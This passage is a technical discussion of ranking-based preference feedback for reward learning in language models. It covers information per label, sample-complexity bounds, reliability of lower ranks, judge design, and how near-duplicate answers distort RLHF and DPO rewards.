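Hajek and colleagues also analyse splitting rankings so that each option appears in only one pair, which keeps the pairs independent. A ranking of four then yields two pairs, such as A–B and C–D, with a total trace of 1.0, compared with 1.92 for the full ranking. A ranking of nine yields four pairs and keeps only a third of the information. They prove that, with randomly assigned items, this method still comes within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable error. This bound ignores constant factors, however, and losing half or two thirds of the information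 is expensive for someone paying for labels.

### Unequal utilities and what the trace hides

A stage's trace is largest when the options are equally good. In the running example, the first choice has a trace of 1 − (64 + 16 + 4 + 1)/225 = 0.62, compared with 0.75 if all four answers were equally good. The second choice's trace depends on which answer came first. It is 0.57 if A or D came first, 0.43 if B did and 0.52 if C did. The average, weighted by each answer's chance of coming first, is 0.53. The third choice adds 0.39, for a total of 1.54.

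Pairs also carry less information when utilities are unequal. A random pair from these four answers has an average trace of 0.36, so by this measure the full ranking carries as much information as 4.2 such pairs, slightly more than when utilities are equal.

Inverting the full matrix shows which utility differences a label helps to estimate, which the trace does not show. The table gives the standard errors for 1,000 labels of each kind. The true difference is 0.69 both between A and B and between C and D.

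| Label | Trace per label | Standard error, A–B gap | Standard error, C–D gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-best | 0.62 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| Top-2 | 1.15 | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| Full ranking | 1.54 | 0.059 | 0.063 |

A first choice helps compare two answers only when one of them wins. A or B wins 80% of the time and C or D wins the other 20%, so 1,000 single-best labels contain about 800 useful comparisons of A with B but only about 200 of C with D. Adding the second rank reduces the error in comparing C with D by 38% and the error in comparing A with B by 19%. Adding the third reduces the C–D error by a further 32% and the A–B error by a further 4%, so almost all of its benefit is in comparing the weaker answers.

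These standard errors are large-sample approximations that rely on the estimates being roughly normal. Han and Xu prove that this holds for several likelihood-based estimators as the number of compared items grows.

Rare winners also cause problems under noise distributions other than Gumbel. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) compares full rankings with single-best labels for a broad family of noise distributions that includes the normal and the logistic. The learner repeatedly receives labels on the same K items and must put the items in order, with mistakes allowed only between items whose utilities differ by less than ε. With full rankings, the number of labels needed is at most of order V/ε², where V is an upper limit on the noise variance, and it grows only logarithmically with K. With single-best labels,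 the number also depends on the smallest winning probability in the set, which is 1/15 in the running example, because an item that almost never wins is hard to place from winners alone.

### Why a larger candidate set barely helps a single-best label

At equal utilities, a single-best label has a trace of 1 − 1/K, which approaches 1 as K grows but never reaches it. A pair of equal options has a trace of 0.5, so by this measure the label gives less information than two such pairs, however many answers the judge chose from. More options mean more comparisons per label, but each option also wins less often, and the two effects nearly cancel.

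Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove a related result for a search problem. A learner has n items and, in each round, shows K of them to a judge who follows the sequential choice model. The learner may use earlier results to decide which items to show next. It must eventually name one item that is nearly the best, meaning that this item would beat the true best with probability above 1/2 − ε, and it may fail with probability at most δ. The table shows how the number of rounds grows in the hardest cases, up to constant factors:

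| Feedback per round | No method can need fewer than | Known method needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| Single-best label | (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) | (n/ε²) ln(K/δ) |
| Top-k ranking | (n/(kε²)) ln(1/δ) | (n/(kε²)) ln(K/δ) |

With single-best labels, the lower bound does not depend on K, the number of items shown at a time, and the upper bound depends on it only logarithmically. Showing ten items instead of two therefore does not improve the order of growth. Top-k rankings reduce both bounds by a factor of k.

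One of their algorithms, Trace-the-Best, shows how the cancellation works. It shows the current champion with K − 1 challengers for (2K/ε²) ln(2n/δ) rounds. The group's most frequent winner becomes the new champion if it beats the current one by a clear enough margin, and the algorithm then moves on to the next challengers. Using larger groups reduces the number of groups, but each needs proportionally more rounds. With 100 items, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 328,000 rounds for pairs, 182,000 for groups of ten and 166,000 for all 100 items together. The total is proportional to K/(K − 1), the inverse of the trace, so even the largest group reduces the rounds by only about half compared with pairs. With top-3 rankings, groups of ten need about 61,000 rounds.

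The lower bound has a similar explanation. To be confident that one item is best, the learner must rule out, for each other item, the possibility that it is slightly better. Observing the winner among K nearly equal items provides evidence of order ε²/K about each item shown, so the total is of order ε² however large K is. The learner therefore needs on the order of n/ε² rounds to collect enough evidence about all n items.

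Saha and Gopalan also explain the result informally by how much information the feedback carries. A winner carries at most about ln K nats, and a top-k ranking about k times as much. But ln K keeps growing with K, while the trace of the Fisher information levels off at 1, so Fisher information better explains the lack of improvement from larger K.

The result is similar when the learner has to rank all n items. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) shows that this requires on the order of (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) rounds with single-best labels for any K, and that top-k rankings again reduce the number of rounds by a factor of k.

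All these results assume that the sequential choice model is exactly right and that the learner can show the same items as often as it likes. They count rounds, so a round with ten answers to read counts the same as a round with two. They also describe the hardest cases, in which many items are nearly as good as the best.

Single-best labels can do much better when one item is far ahead. If A has weight 100 and three other answers have weight 1, a single-best label has a trace of 0.057, while a comparison of A with one rival has a trace of 0.020. The label provides nearly as much information as three such comparisons because it compares A with all three rivals at once. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, find the same pattern for the search problem. Their guarantee for single-best labels is proportional to the largest total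 weight of any K items, divided by K, with the best item's weight set to 1. For K = 5, this factor is about 0.21 if every other item has a weight of 0.01, but it rises to 0.99 if the others have a weight of 0.99, so larger sets then bring almost no benefit.

### Learning one reward function from many prompts

In language model training, a shared reward function lets the learner combine rankings from different prompts. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) analyse this setting with a linear reward in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. The coefficients are unknown, and the length of the coefficient vector is at most B.

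In each of T rounds, the learner receives a random prompt, shows up to K answers and gets a full ranking of them. It then outputs a policy. The researchers measure the suboptimality gap, which is the average reward lost by using this policy instead of always giving the best answer. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, shows sets of answers about which its estimates are most uncertain on average. If every set has K answers, the main term of its guarantee is

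$$\text{gap} \lesssim \frac{d}{\sqrt{K\,T}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of B. Quadrupling the number of answers per ranking thus halves the bound, just as quadrupling the number of rankings would. The researchers also prove that no method can guarantee a gap below the order of d/(K√T) in every case. The two bounds differ by a factor of √K, or 3 for nine answers. Fisher information suggests that the upper bound is closer to the truth. The trace of a full ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, which would divide the number of rankings needed by K. The lower bound would allow division by K².

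Earlier guarantees got worse with longer rankings. Lee et al. compare their result with those of Zhu et al. (2023; not the team behind Mult-DPO), Mukherjee et al. (2024) and Thekumparampil et al. (2024). The last column shows how each bound changes when K rises from 2 to 8 with everything else fixed.

| Result | Quantity bounded | Bound | Change from K = 2 to K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and others | suboptimality gap | e^B K² √(d/T) | 16 times as large |
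| Mukherjee and others | prediction error | e^B K³ d/√T | 64 times as large |
| Thekumparampil and others | prediction error | e^B K³ d/√T | 64 times as large |
| Lee and colleagues, upper | suboptimality gap | d/√(KT) | half as large |
| Lee and colleagues, lower | suboptimality gap | d/(K√T) | a quarter as large |

An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, and a loose proof can set that limit far too high, so the older bounds do not show that longer rankings make learning worse. Proofs of this kind need a minimum value for the curvature of the loss. A simple way to get one is to assume that every option has the smallest probability the reward limits allow. With K options and rewards between −B and B, that probability is at least e^(−2B)/K. The curvature involves products of two probabilities, so this shortcut introduces a factor of 1/K² and an exponential in B. It also leaves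 out the information added by the extra stages and pairs in a longer ranking.

To avoid these losses, Lee and colleagues use a sharper property of the softmax loss, which bounds the error in the coefficients without any power of K. For the proof only, they also separate a limited number of high-uncertainty rounds from the others. In those other rounds, the estimates are accurate enough to use the actual curvature instead of its worst case, which removes the exponential in B from the main term.

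The rounds with high uncertainty contribute a second term, d²K⁴e^(6B)/T, which grows with K. It shrinks faster than the main term as T increases, but it starts out much larger. With d = 5, B = 1 and K = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term becomes larger only after about eight trillion rounds. The theorem therefore shows that longer rankings eventually improve the guarantee, but not that they help at realistic sample sizes.

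The evidence for smaller samples comes from simulations, in which larger sets consistently helped M-AUPO. One was a synthetic test with five features, 200 rounds and K from 2 to 10. At the end, the gap was 0.14 for a pairwise method, 0.08 for random sets of five, and 0.04 for M-AUPO with sets of five. On Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt, random sets of three and the pairwise method both had a gap of 0.21, while M-AUPO with sets of three reached 0.17. So part of the benefit comes from the choice of answers. The comparisons use equal numbers of rounds, so the methods with larger sets had more answers ranked. On Nectar, an existing reward model supplied the utilities for the rankings, so the results don't show how carefully people would rank the lower places.

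### When extra ranks add little

Rankings give little information about the size of utility gaps when the gaps are large. Suppose the four answers have weights 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. About 74% of judges give the same full ranking, A, B, C, D. The three stages have traces of 0.18, 0.17 and 0.15, so the full ranking totals 0.50, no more than one comparison between two equally good answers. Hajek and colleagues limit the utilities to the range from −b to b because the utility of an option that always wins cannot be estimated. Their error guarantee for rankings of three or more items contains a factor of e^(4b).

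Near-deterministic rankings are still very useful for learning the order. Alovisetti and colleagues show that when the noise is known to be almost zero, the number of full rankings needed to order K distinct items falls to the order of ln(K/δ), up to smaller factors. With single-best labels, the same item would keep winning and the others would stay unordered. But the extra ranks may add little information about the gaps between items, which also matter for a policy trained on rewards.

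The missing information about gaps matters even more when utilities change over time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, study a learner whose environment may change the utilities arbitrarily, even adversarially, from round to round. The judge ranks actions by their average utility so far, using the sequential choice model with utilities divided by a temperature. A low temperature makes the rankings nearly deterministic. They prove that if the temperature is too low, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round relative to the best fixed action shrinks towards zero. An action can get the same rank whether its average lead is small or large, so the learner can't tell how close the others are to overtaking it.

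Lower ranks also add little if only the winner matters and the contenders are already clear. In the running example, the third rank reduces the standard error of the A–B gap only from 0.061 to 0.059. This is compatible with the k-fold saving in the search for the best item, which applies when many items are close to the best and the runners-up are serious contenders. Saha and Gopalan find that when most items are clearly worse, the learner still has to show every item a few times, which takes at least on the order of (n/K) ln(1/δ) rounds for any k. With 100 items and sets of five, showing each item once takes 20 rounds, however many ranks are requested.

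## Designing the ranking question: how many options, how many ranks, and who ranks

The designer must weigh the information each extra rank adds against the time it takes and how carefully judges choose it. A fourth answer takes time to read, and a third rank helps only if the judge has a real preference among the remaining answers.

### How many options to show

The main argument for a larger candidate set is that a judge reads each answer once, while the information in a full ranking grows roughly in proportion to K. Larger sets also save queries when the judge is an AI model. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on the task. A single query therefore implied 3, 6 or 10 pairwise comparisons. RL-VLM-F, an earlier pairwise method, needs two queries for one comparison, the first to analyse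 the images and the second to name the better one.

The same researchers did not assume that larger sets are better. A larger set is more likely to contain images that look almost alike, and the judge has to reason about more of them at once. People who rank long answers face the same two problems and also get tired.

A longer task could even change the first choice. In a survey about planting cork oaks in southern Spain, Caparros, Oviedo and Campos (2008), in *Would You Choose Your Preferred Option?*, compared single choices with the first rank of a ranking task and found no statistically significant difference between the estimated preferences. Earlier studies had found a difference, which Caparros and colleagues attribute to shortcomings in how those studies compared the two. According to *Are ranking preferences information methods comparable with the choice experiment information*, Akaichi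 and others confirmed the result in 2013 but found that people's responses differed more when there were more options. The survey evidence therefore supports asking for extra ranks more strongly for small sets of options than for large ones.

### Are lower ranks less reliable?

If judges order their lower choices carelessly, including those ranks shrinks the estimated utility gaps. The sequential choice model measures gaps relative to the noise, so careless choices between different options look like careful choices between similar ones. Chapman and Staelin raised the problem in 1982. Hausman and Ruud (1987) found it in a study of mobile phones in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*. Their estimates shrank as they included more ranks. *Essays on Finite Mixture Models*, which describes both studies, suggests that respondents may not know some of the options, or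 may not care how they order the ones they dislike.

Careful judges can produce the same pattern, however. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, consider three options with utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Everyone ranks them consistently, but the noise is normal instead of Gumbel, with the same variance. The researchers calculated which estimates the sequential choice model would approach in an unlimited sample:

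| | Best option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 2.22 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Estimate from first choices | 2.33 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Estimate from full rankings | 1.97 | 0.95 | 0 |

Adding the second rank reduces the two estimates by 15% and 27%, even though nobody ranked carelessly. It also makes the model worse at predicting first choices. The best option is ranked first 68.6% of the time. The model reproduces this figure exactly when fitted to first choices, but predicts 66.7% when fitted to full rankings.

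Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, tried to separate the two explanations by fitting both the sequential choice model and a probit, which assumes normal noise. They first simulated rankings of eight options with four kinds of noise. With normal, logistic or uniform noise, the sequential choice model's estimates shrank as the researchers added ranks, and the probit's shrank much less. With Gumbel noise, the sequential choice model's estimates were stable and the probit's grew. The probit was therefore more robust to noise it did not assume, although neither model was stable under all four kinds.

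Nair and colleagues then let each rank have its own noise level in two real surveys. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. Under the sequential choice model, choices were noisier at the second, fourth and fifth ranks, but the differences were significant only at the 10% level. Under the probit, noise was also higher at lower ranks, but not significantly. Nair and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the students ranked reliably, but 91 people is a small sample for that conclusion. The second survey had 903 observations from Hong Kong minibus operators, who ranked four hypothetical buses. Here the decline in reliability was significant under both models, but much smaller under the probit. So lower ranks probably do contain more noise, but the sequential choice model exaggerates how much.

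### Noise scales, cut-offs and mixed abilities

One remedy, which Hausman and Ruud considered, keeps every rank but gives each stage its own noise scale. At stage j, the judge picks option i from the remaining options with probability

$$P_j(i) = \frac{e^{\mu_j u_i}}{\sum_{l\ \text{remaining}} e^{\mu_j u_l}}, \qquad \mu_1 = 1$$

The analyst estimates the scales μ along with the utilities. A scale of 0.5 doubles the spread of the noise, so two-to-one odds between C and D fall to 1.41 to one. Nair and colleagues found in simulations that estimating the scales makes the utility estimates less precise. It also implies that the judge makes a series of separate choices, because, as Yan and Yoo point out, sorting the options once by their noisy values cannot produce stage-specific coefficients of this kind.

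The other remedy is to drop the lower ranks. Analysts fit the utilities to the first rank, then to the first two, and so on, and stop before the estimates change by more than chance would explain. Chapman and Staelin called the resulting number of ranks the explosion depth. Dropping ranks from a finished dataset wastes the time judges spent on them. Developers can instead collect full rankings in a small pilot, find the explosion depth, and ask for only that many ranks in the main study.

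Both remedies treat all judges alike. Suppose 10% of judges can name only their favourite and the other 90% can rank everything. A single cut-off must then discard all the lower ranks, including the reliable ones from the 90%. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, instead estimate how many ranks people can manage. In their model, a judge with ability c ranks the best c options by utility and orders the rest at random. If π_c is the share of judges with ability c, a full ranking has the probability

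$$P(1 \succ \dots \succ K) = \sum_{c=0}^{K-1} \pi_c\, \frac{1}{(K-c)!} \prod_{j=1}^{c} \frac{w_j}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} w_l}$$

The factorial counts the possible orders of the options that the judge cannot rank and so orders at random. Suppose answers A to D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and that 30% of judges can rank only the best answer, 30% the best two and 40% all four. The ranking A, B, C, D then has a probability of 0.154, and A, B, D, C has 0.113. With A and B in the first two places, the odds of C rather than D coming third are 1.36 to one, although their weights imply two to one. An analyst who treated every judge's third choice as a real preference would estimate the utility gap between C and D as 0.31 instead of 0.69.

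*Essays on Finite Mixture Models*, which contains a chapter on the same model, reports a simulation with these shares. In 10,000 artificial surveys of 1,000 people, the ordinary full-ranking model gave biased utility estimates, while the mixed-ability model gave unbiased estimates that were more precise than those from first choices alone. The mixed-ability model also had the smallest standard errors when applied to the 91 Dutch students.

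### What a noisy third rank is worth

Suppose judges make the first two picks carefully but the third with μ = 0.5. This multiplies the information in the third pick by μ², though the loss is partly offset because noisier choices are less predictable. In the four-answer example, the third pick's Fisher information (measured by the trace) falls from 0.39 to 0.12, about 30% of what a careful pick would add. It therefore raises the total from 1.15 to 1.27 instead of 1.54.

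The noisy rank can also do harm if the analyst treats it as careful. The table shows three ways to use 1,000 rankings to estimate the gap between C and D, whose true value is 0.69:

| Use of the noisy third rank | Value the estimate approaches | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.69 | 0.093 |
| Include it with the correct noise scale | 0.69 | 0.080 |
| Include it as if it were careful | 0.47 | about 0.06 |

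The third estimate has the smallest standard error, but it is off by 0.22, and more data will not correct this bias. With fewer than about 90 rankings, it would still be better than leaving out the third rank, because chance errors are then larger than the bias. The gap between A and B hardly changes, since judges mostly settle it in their first two picks. A developer who only needs to identify the best answer can therefore tolerate a noisy third rank more easily than one who needs accurate rewards for weak answers.

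### Which options to show

The simplest approach is to draw the options at random, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* does with stored images. Random sets do not depend on a model's current estimates, but many contain comparisons whose outcome is already clear.

Survey designers can instead choose all the sets in advance. In *Rank-order conjoint experiments*, Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek propose a D-optimality criterion for rankings, which favours the sets that maximise the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. A larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region for the coefficients, so a design scores poorly if it estimates some of them precisely and others hardly at all.

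M-AUPO, the algorithm by Lee and colleagues, chooses each set after updating its estimates from the previous rankings. It starts with the most informative pair, then keeps adding the answer that raises the average uncertainty most. It stops when every remaining answer would lower the average or when the set reaches its maximum size. The researchers give one version of the score for the joint ranking likelihood and another for split pairs. The second is easier to calculate by hand. For a set of K answers, it is

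$$f = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})\, v_{ij}$$

Here p_ij is the estimated probability that answer i beats answer j, and v_ij measures the uncertainty about the gap between their utilities, much like a variance. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have estimated weights of 8, 4, 2 and 0.02, and their utilities have uncertainties of 1, 2, 3 and 1. For each pair, v_ij is the sum of the two answers' uncertainties.

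| Pair | p(1 − p) | v | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–C | 0.222 | 5 | 1.111 |
| A–B | 0.222 | 3 | 0.667 |
| A–C | 0.160 | 4 | 0.640 |
| C–D | 0.010 | 4 | 0.039 |
| B–D | 0.005 | 3 | 0.015 |
| A–D | 0.002 | 2 | 0.005 |

1. B and C have the largest product, so the algorithm starts with them. Their score is 1.111/2 = 0.556.
2. Adding A would raise the score to (1.111 + 0.667 + 0.640)/3 = 0.806. Adding D would lower it to 0.388. The algorithm adds A.
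3. Adding D to these three would lower the score to 0.619, so the algorithm stops and shows A, B and C.

D is excluded because the judge would almost certainly rank it last. Dividing by K makes the score measure information per answer shown, so a new answer must add enough information to be worth the time spent reading it. Without the division, adding any answer would raise the score.

The score does less to exclude near-duplicates. If all the estimated utilities are equal, it reduces to a quarter of the total squared distance of the answers from their average, with distance measured by the current uncertainty. Adding an answer never reduces this total, so the algorithm fills the set to its maximum size, even if the last answer is nearly the same as another in the set. A developer may want to remove near-duplicates first.

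The greedy procedure is a shortcut, because finding the highest-scoring set exactly is generally too hard. It also relies on a linear reward with known features, which makes the uncertainty easy to calculate; with a neural reward model, the uncertainty would have to be approximated. The score also assumes that judges are as careful with close calls as with easy ones, although the algorithm is designed to give them close calls.

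### People and AI models as judges

No recent study seems to have timed people both ranking long model answers and judging the same answers in pairs, or measured how their reliability changes from the first rank to the last. The evidence on lower ranks comes mainly from surveys about products such as phones, game consoles and buses. Respondents can compare buses by price and range at a glance, but they must read and remember several long answers before ranking them, so the decline in reliability could be steeper for long answers.

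Query counts for AI judges are easier to find than measured times. In preliminary runs, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* used one ranking query per training round, compared with four for ordinary pairwise labels and eight for RL-VLM-F. The ranking query contains more images, though, so the cost does not fall eightfold. The researchers discard any reply that is not a valid ranking of all the images, and a longer list gives the judge more chances to omit or repeat an image.

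AI judges don't tire, but unlike rankings from a thousand people, a thousand rankings from one model measure that model's preferences very precisely without showing whether people share them. If the judge always gives the same ranking for the same prompt, repeating the query adds nothing.

Human and AI judges alike may favour an answer because of its position in the list. Suppose A's utility is 0.69 higher than B's, so that A wins 66.7% of the time without position bias, and that being listed first adds 0.3 to an answer's utility. If A is always listed before B, the estimated gap is 0.99. If the order is random, A wins 66.3% of the time and the estimated gap is 0.68. Shuffling therefore removes almost all of the bias in this case, though it leaves some extra noise. For an AI judge, the developer can also repeat the query with the list rotated. With K answers, K rotations put each answer in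 each position once but require K times as many queries.

The same repetition measures reliability at each rank. The developer shows a judge the same four answers twice, in different orders, and compares the two rankings. If the first choice usually stays the same but third and fourth place swap half the time, the judge's third choice is close to random, and k should be 2. People may remember their earlier ranking, so they need a longer interval between the two tasks.

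### Ties and "cannot tell"

Forcing a strict order keeps the data simple, and close calls are informative if judges follow their slight preferences. But if judges instead pick at random in 30% of comparisons between A and B, A's win rate falls from 66.7% to 61.7%, and the estimated gap between the two falls from 0.69 to 0.48.

A tie option lets judges report that they see no difference, but it also lets them avoid careful comparison, so it can reduce the information gained from what would have been the most informative pairs. Stata's ranking command offers Efron's method, an approximation from survival analysis, for data with tied ranks.

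"Cannot tell" should be a separate answer from "equally good". A judge who cannot check the mathematics in answer D has given no evidence that D is worse than A, so the record should leave D out of that judge's candidate set instead of listing it as unranked. Judges may stop ranking when they run out of clear preferences. The likelihood can combine rankings of different lengths, as long as the decision to stop does not depend on how close the remaining answers seemed on that occasion.

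### Information per minute

Because no measured times are available, this comparison assumes that a long answer takes one minute to read, a short one six seconds, and each comparison between two answers 15 seconds. To pick the best of several answers, the judge compares the current favourite with each of the others in turn. With four answers, a single-best label takes three comparisons, a top-2 ranking five and a full ranking six.

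The next table gives the trace per minute for equally good answers. In the last column, the second pick has a noise scale of 0.7 and the third 0.5, and the analyst knows both.

| Label | Minutes, long answers | Long answers | Short answers | Long answers, noisy lower ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2.25 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| Single-best of four | 4.75 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Top-2 of four | 5.25 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
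| Full ranking of four | 5.50 | 0.35 | 1.01 | 0.22 |

With long answers and careful judges, a full ranking gives 57% more information per minute than pairs. With short answers, pairs give slightly more, because comparing takes longer than reading. The two are equal when reading an answer takes about 0.6 times as long as a comparison. Ranking long answers also loses its advantage when the lower ranks are noisy. The single-best label gives the least information per minute in every column, since the judge reads four answers but reports only which is best.

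Once the judge has read the answers, however, further ranks take little time. Even in the noisy case, the second rank takes half a minute and adds 0.33, and the third takes a quarter of a minute and adds 0.13. Per minute, each adds at least twice the 0.22 gained by starting a new pair.

The same assumptions suggest a moderate K. For full rankings of long answers by careful judges, the rate rises from 0.31 per minute with three answers to a peak of 0.36 with six, then falls to 0.34 with nine. The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of answers, which eventually outweighs the saving in reading time. The best set size would be larger for judges who sort more efficiently and smaller for those who have to reread answers.

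## Checking whether the sequential choice model fits

All the estimates so far assume that judges choose roughly as the sequential choice model describes. The model's most likely assumption to fail is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the answers in a candidate set usually come from the same language model and often resemble each other.

### Near-copies

Suppose answers A and B each win half the time when judges compare them, and a developer then adds B′, which is B with a few words changed. The sequential choice model gives all three answers the same weight, so A's predicted share falls from one half to one third. But real judges who prefer A have no reason to switch, so A would still win half the time, and B and B′ would share the other half. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with guesses about someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat"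 are equally popular, adding "feline" should not make fewer people choose "dog".

The model goes wrong because it draws the noise for B and B′ separately, whereas a judge who overrates B on some occasion will overrate B′ too. Some random utility models let similar options share noise. In the nested logit, one of the alternatives that Tang and Feng list, two identical options of weight w have a combined weight of 2^λ·w, where λ ranges from 1 for separate noise to 0 for fully shared noise. With λ = 0.5, A's share would be 41%. The developer has to decide beforehand which answers to group.

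Second choices expose the problem clearly. Suppose that judges who favour B rank both versions above A, and that A's supporters order B and B′ at random. The estimated utility gap between A and B then depends on which part of the data the analyst uses:

| Data | Estimated utility of A minus that of B |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons of A with B | 0 |
| First choices among A, B and B′ | +0.69 |
| Second choices after B or B′ came first | no finite value, since A never wins |
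| Full rankings, joint ranking likelihood | −0.25 |
| Full rankings, split into pairs | 0 |

First choices make A look better than B, and the joint ranking likelihood makes it look worse.

### What near-copies do to trained models

Xu and colleagues tested the effect on a reward model built from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and sampled answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the judges, instructing it to favor an informative answer in 70% of queries and a concise one in the rest.

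One training set had 800 queries, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. The other had 800 queries, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. In both sets, the simulated judges picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices in 1,000 test pairs, which a model could match by always favouring GPT-4. After training on sets of four, its accuracy on the test pairs was below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

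The three GPT-4 answers had split the majority's vote. Each won about 23% of the time, while the GPT-3.5 answer won 30%, so the softmax gave the GPT-3.5 answer the highest utility. If independence held, a concise answer that wins 30% of its pairwise comparisons with informative answers would win only 12.5% of the time against three of them at once.

The experiment covers one prompt, and its judges were simulated, but the mechanism is general. Xu and colleagues prove a result for a population in which each person likes one of two kinds of answer and is indifferent within each kind. Let ζ be the share of answers of the more popular kind that the language model writes. As the data grow, the trained policy almost always writes the less popular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular one is below

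$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1 - \zeta)^K}$$

F is the average share of the popular kind in candidate sets that contain both kinds. The fitted reward favours whichever kind judges choose more often than its average share of these sets. With pairs, F is always one half, so the majority wins. With four options and 80% of the model's answers of the popular kind (ζ = 0.8), F is 0.66, so the reward favours the less popular kind even if 60% of judges prefer the popular one. This failure is more likely when the language model writes mostly popular answers.

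The result holds for DPO as well as for a separate reward model. Its extreme outcome depends on the penalty for leaving the reference model becoming relatively weaker as the dataset grows. Suppose instead that the penalty weight β stays fixed, that every set has two popular answers and one unpopular one, and that 60% of judges prefer the popular kind. Each popular answer then wins 30% of the time and the unpopular one 40%, so the unpopular answer's reward is higher by log(4/3). If the reference model writes the popular kind two thirds of the time, the trained policy does so 60% of the time with β = 1 and only 10% with β = 0.1.

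Xu and colleagues suggest converting such feedback into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion would not help with single-best labels, because when one informative answer loses to another, the label does not record that the losing answer was still better than the concise one. Each informative answer's record against the concise answer is therefore still 23 wins to 30. Lower ranks supply the missing comparisons. The next table gives the estimated probability that the concise answer beats an informative one; the true value is 30%. It assumes the same 70:30 population and the same sets of four, with judges who consistently prefer one kind of answer and are indifferent within each kind.

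| Ranks used | Joint ranking likelihood | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 35% | 39% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |

One extra rank is enough to put the two kinds in the right order. With full rankings, splitting gives the correct value, but the joint ranking likelihood overshoots it. The joint likelihood treats the majority's three successive rejections of the concise answer as independent evidence, although they all come from one fixed preference.

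Some training methods fail even when the feedback only compares pairs of answers. Inclusive learning, which is meant to produce a policy that reflects the diversity of tastes, uses the log-probability of an answer as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and the policy can express each in ten equivalent ways. After training on pairs, the policy expresses the preferred idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the other idea has 100 phrasings instead of ten, the preferred idea's share falls to 13%. Xu and colleagues infer that such methods favour long answers, because there are more ways to write them.

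### Near-copies in pairwise data

Xu and colleagues find failures in reward models and DPO only with three or more options. This result depends on their simple population, in which one reward for each kind of answer fits every pair exactly. When tastes are more varied, no set of rewards fits every pair, and the best-fitting rewards depend on which answers the dataset contains. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a method robust if adding an answer similar to an existing one hardly changes the learned rewards. Standard pairwise reward learning is not robust in this sense.

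*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates the problem to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others voters rank below it. When every pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers by average win rate. Suppose 60% of judges rank A > B > C, 15% rank B > C > A, and 25% rank C > B > A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 75% against C, an average of 57.5%, so A gets the highest reward. If a copy of C is added, A's average stays at 60% but B's rises to 63%, so B gets the highest reward even though no judge has changed their mind about A and B.

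Halving the weights of C and its copy would restore the original order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* proves that a weighted loss can be robust in general if the probability of preferring one answer to another changes smoothly as the answers change. Very small edits can break this condition, since adding the word "not" reverses an answer's meaning while barely changing its wording.

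### Testing the model on ranked data

First choices from a single candidate set cannot show that the model fails, because its utilities can be set to reproduce any winning shares exactly. Top-2 rankings of four options have 12 possible outcomes, and therefore 11 independent probabilities. The model has only three free utilities to fit them, which leaves eight degrees of freedom for testing it.

A simple check is to estimate the utilities separately from first choices and second choices, then compare the combined log-likelihood with that of a single set of utilities fitted to both stages. With four options and many independent rankings, separate utilities would improve the log-likelihood by more than 3.9 only about 5% of the time if the model were right. Comparing the two sets of estimates helps to identify why the model doesn't fit. If judges are noisier at lower ranks, all the gaps between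 utilities shrink by roughly the same factor in the second-choice estimates. If some options are near-copies, particular gaps change a lot or even reverse, as the gap between A and B did above.

The analyst can also tabulate second choices by first choice and compare them with the model's predictions. Suppose 1,000 judges rank A, B and B′ as described earlier. A model fitted to their first choices predicts that, of the 250 who pick B, 167 will put A second and 83 will put B′ second, but all 250 put B′ second.

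Most language model datasets contain only one ranking per prompt, so this table is not available for any single candidate set, but a developer can pool prompts instead. For held-out rankings with k of at least 2, the reward model gives each answer remaining after the first choice a probability of coming second. The developer can use these probabilities to calculate the expected similarity between the first and second choices. Similarity can be measured, for example, by comparing numerical representations of the texts. If the actual second choices are clearly more similar to the winners than expected, the independence assumption fails.

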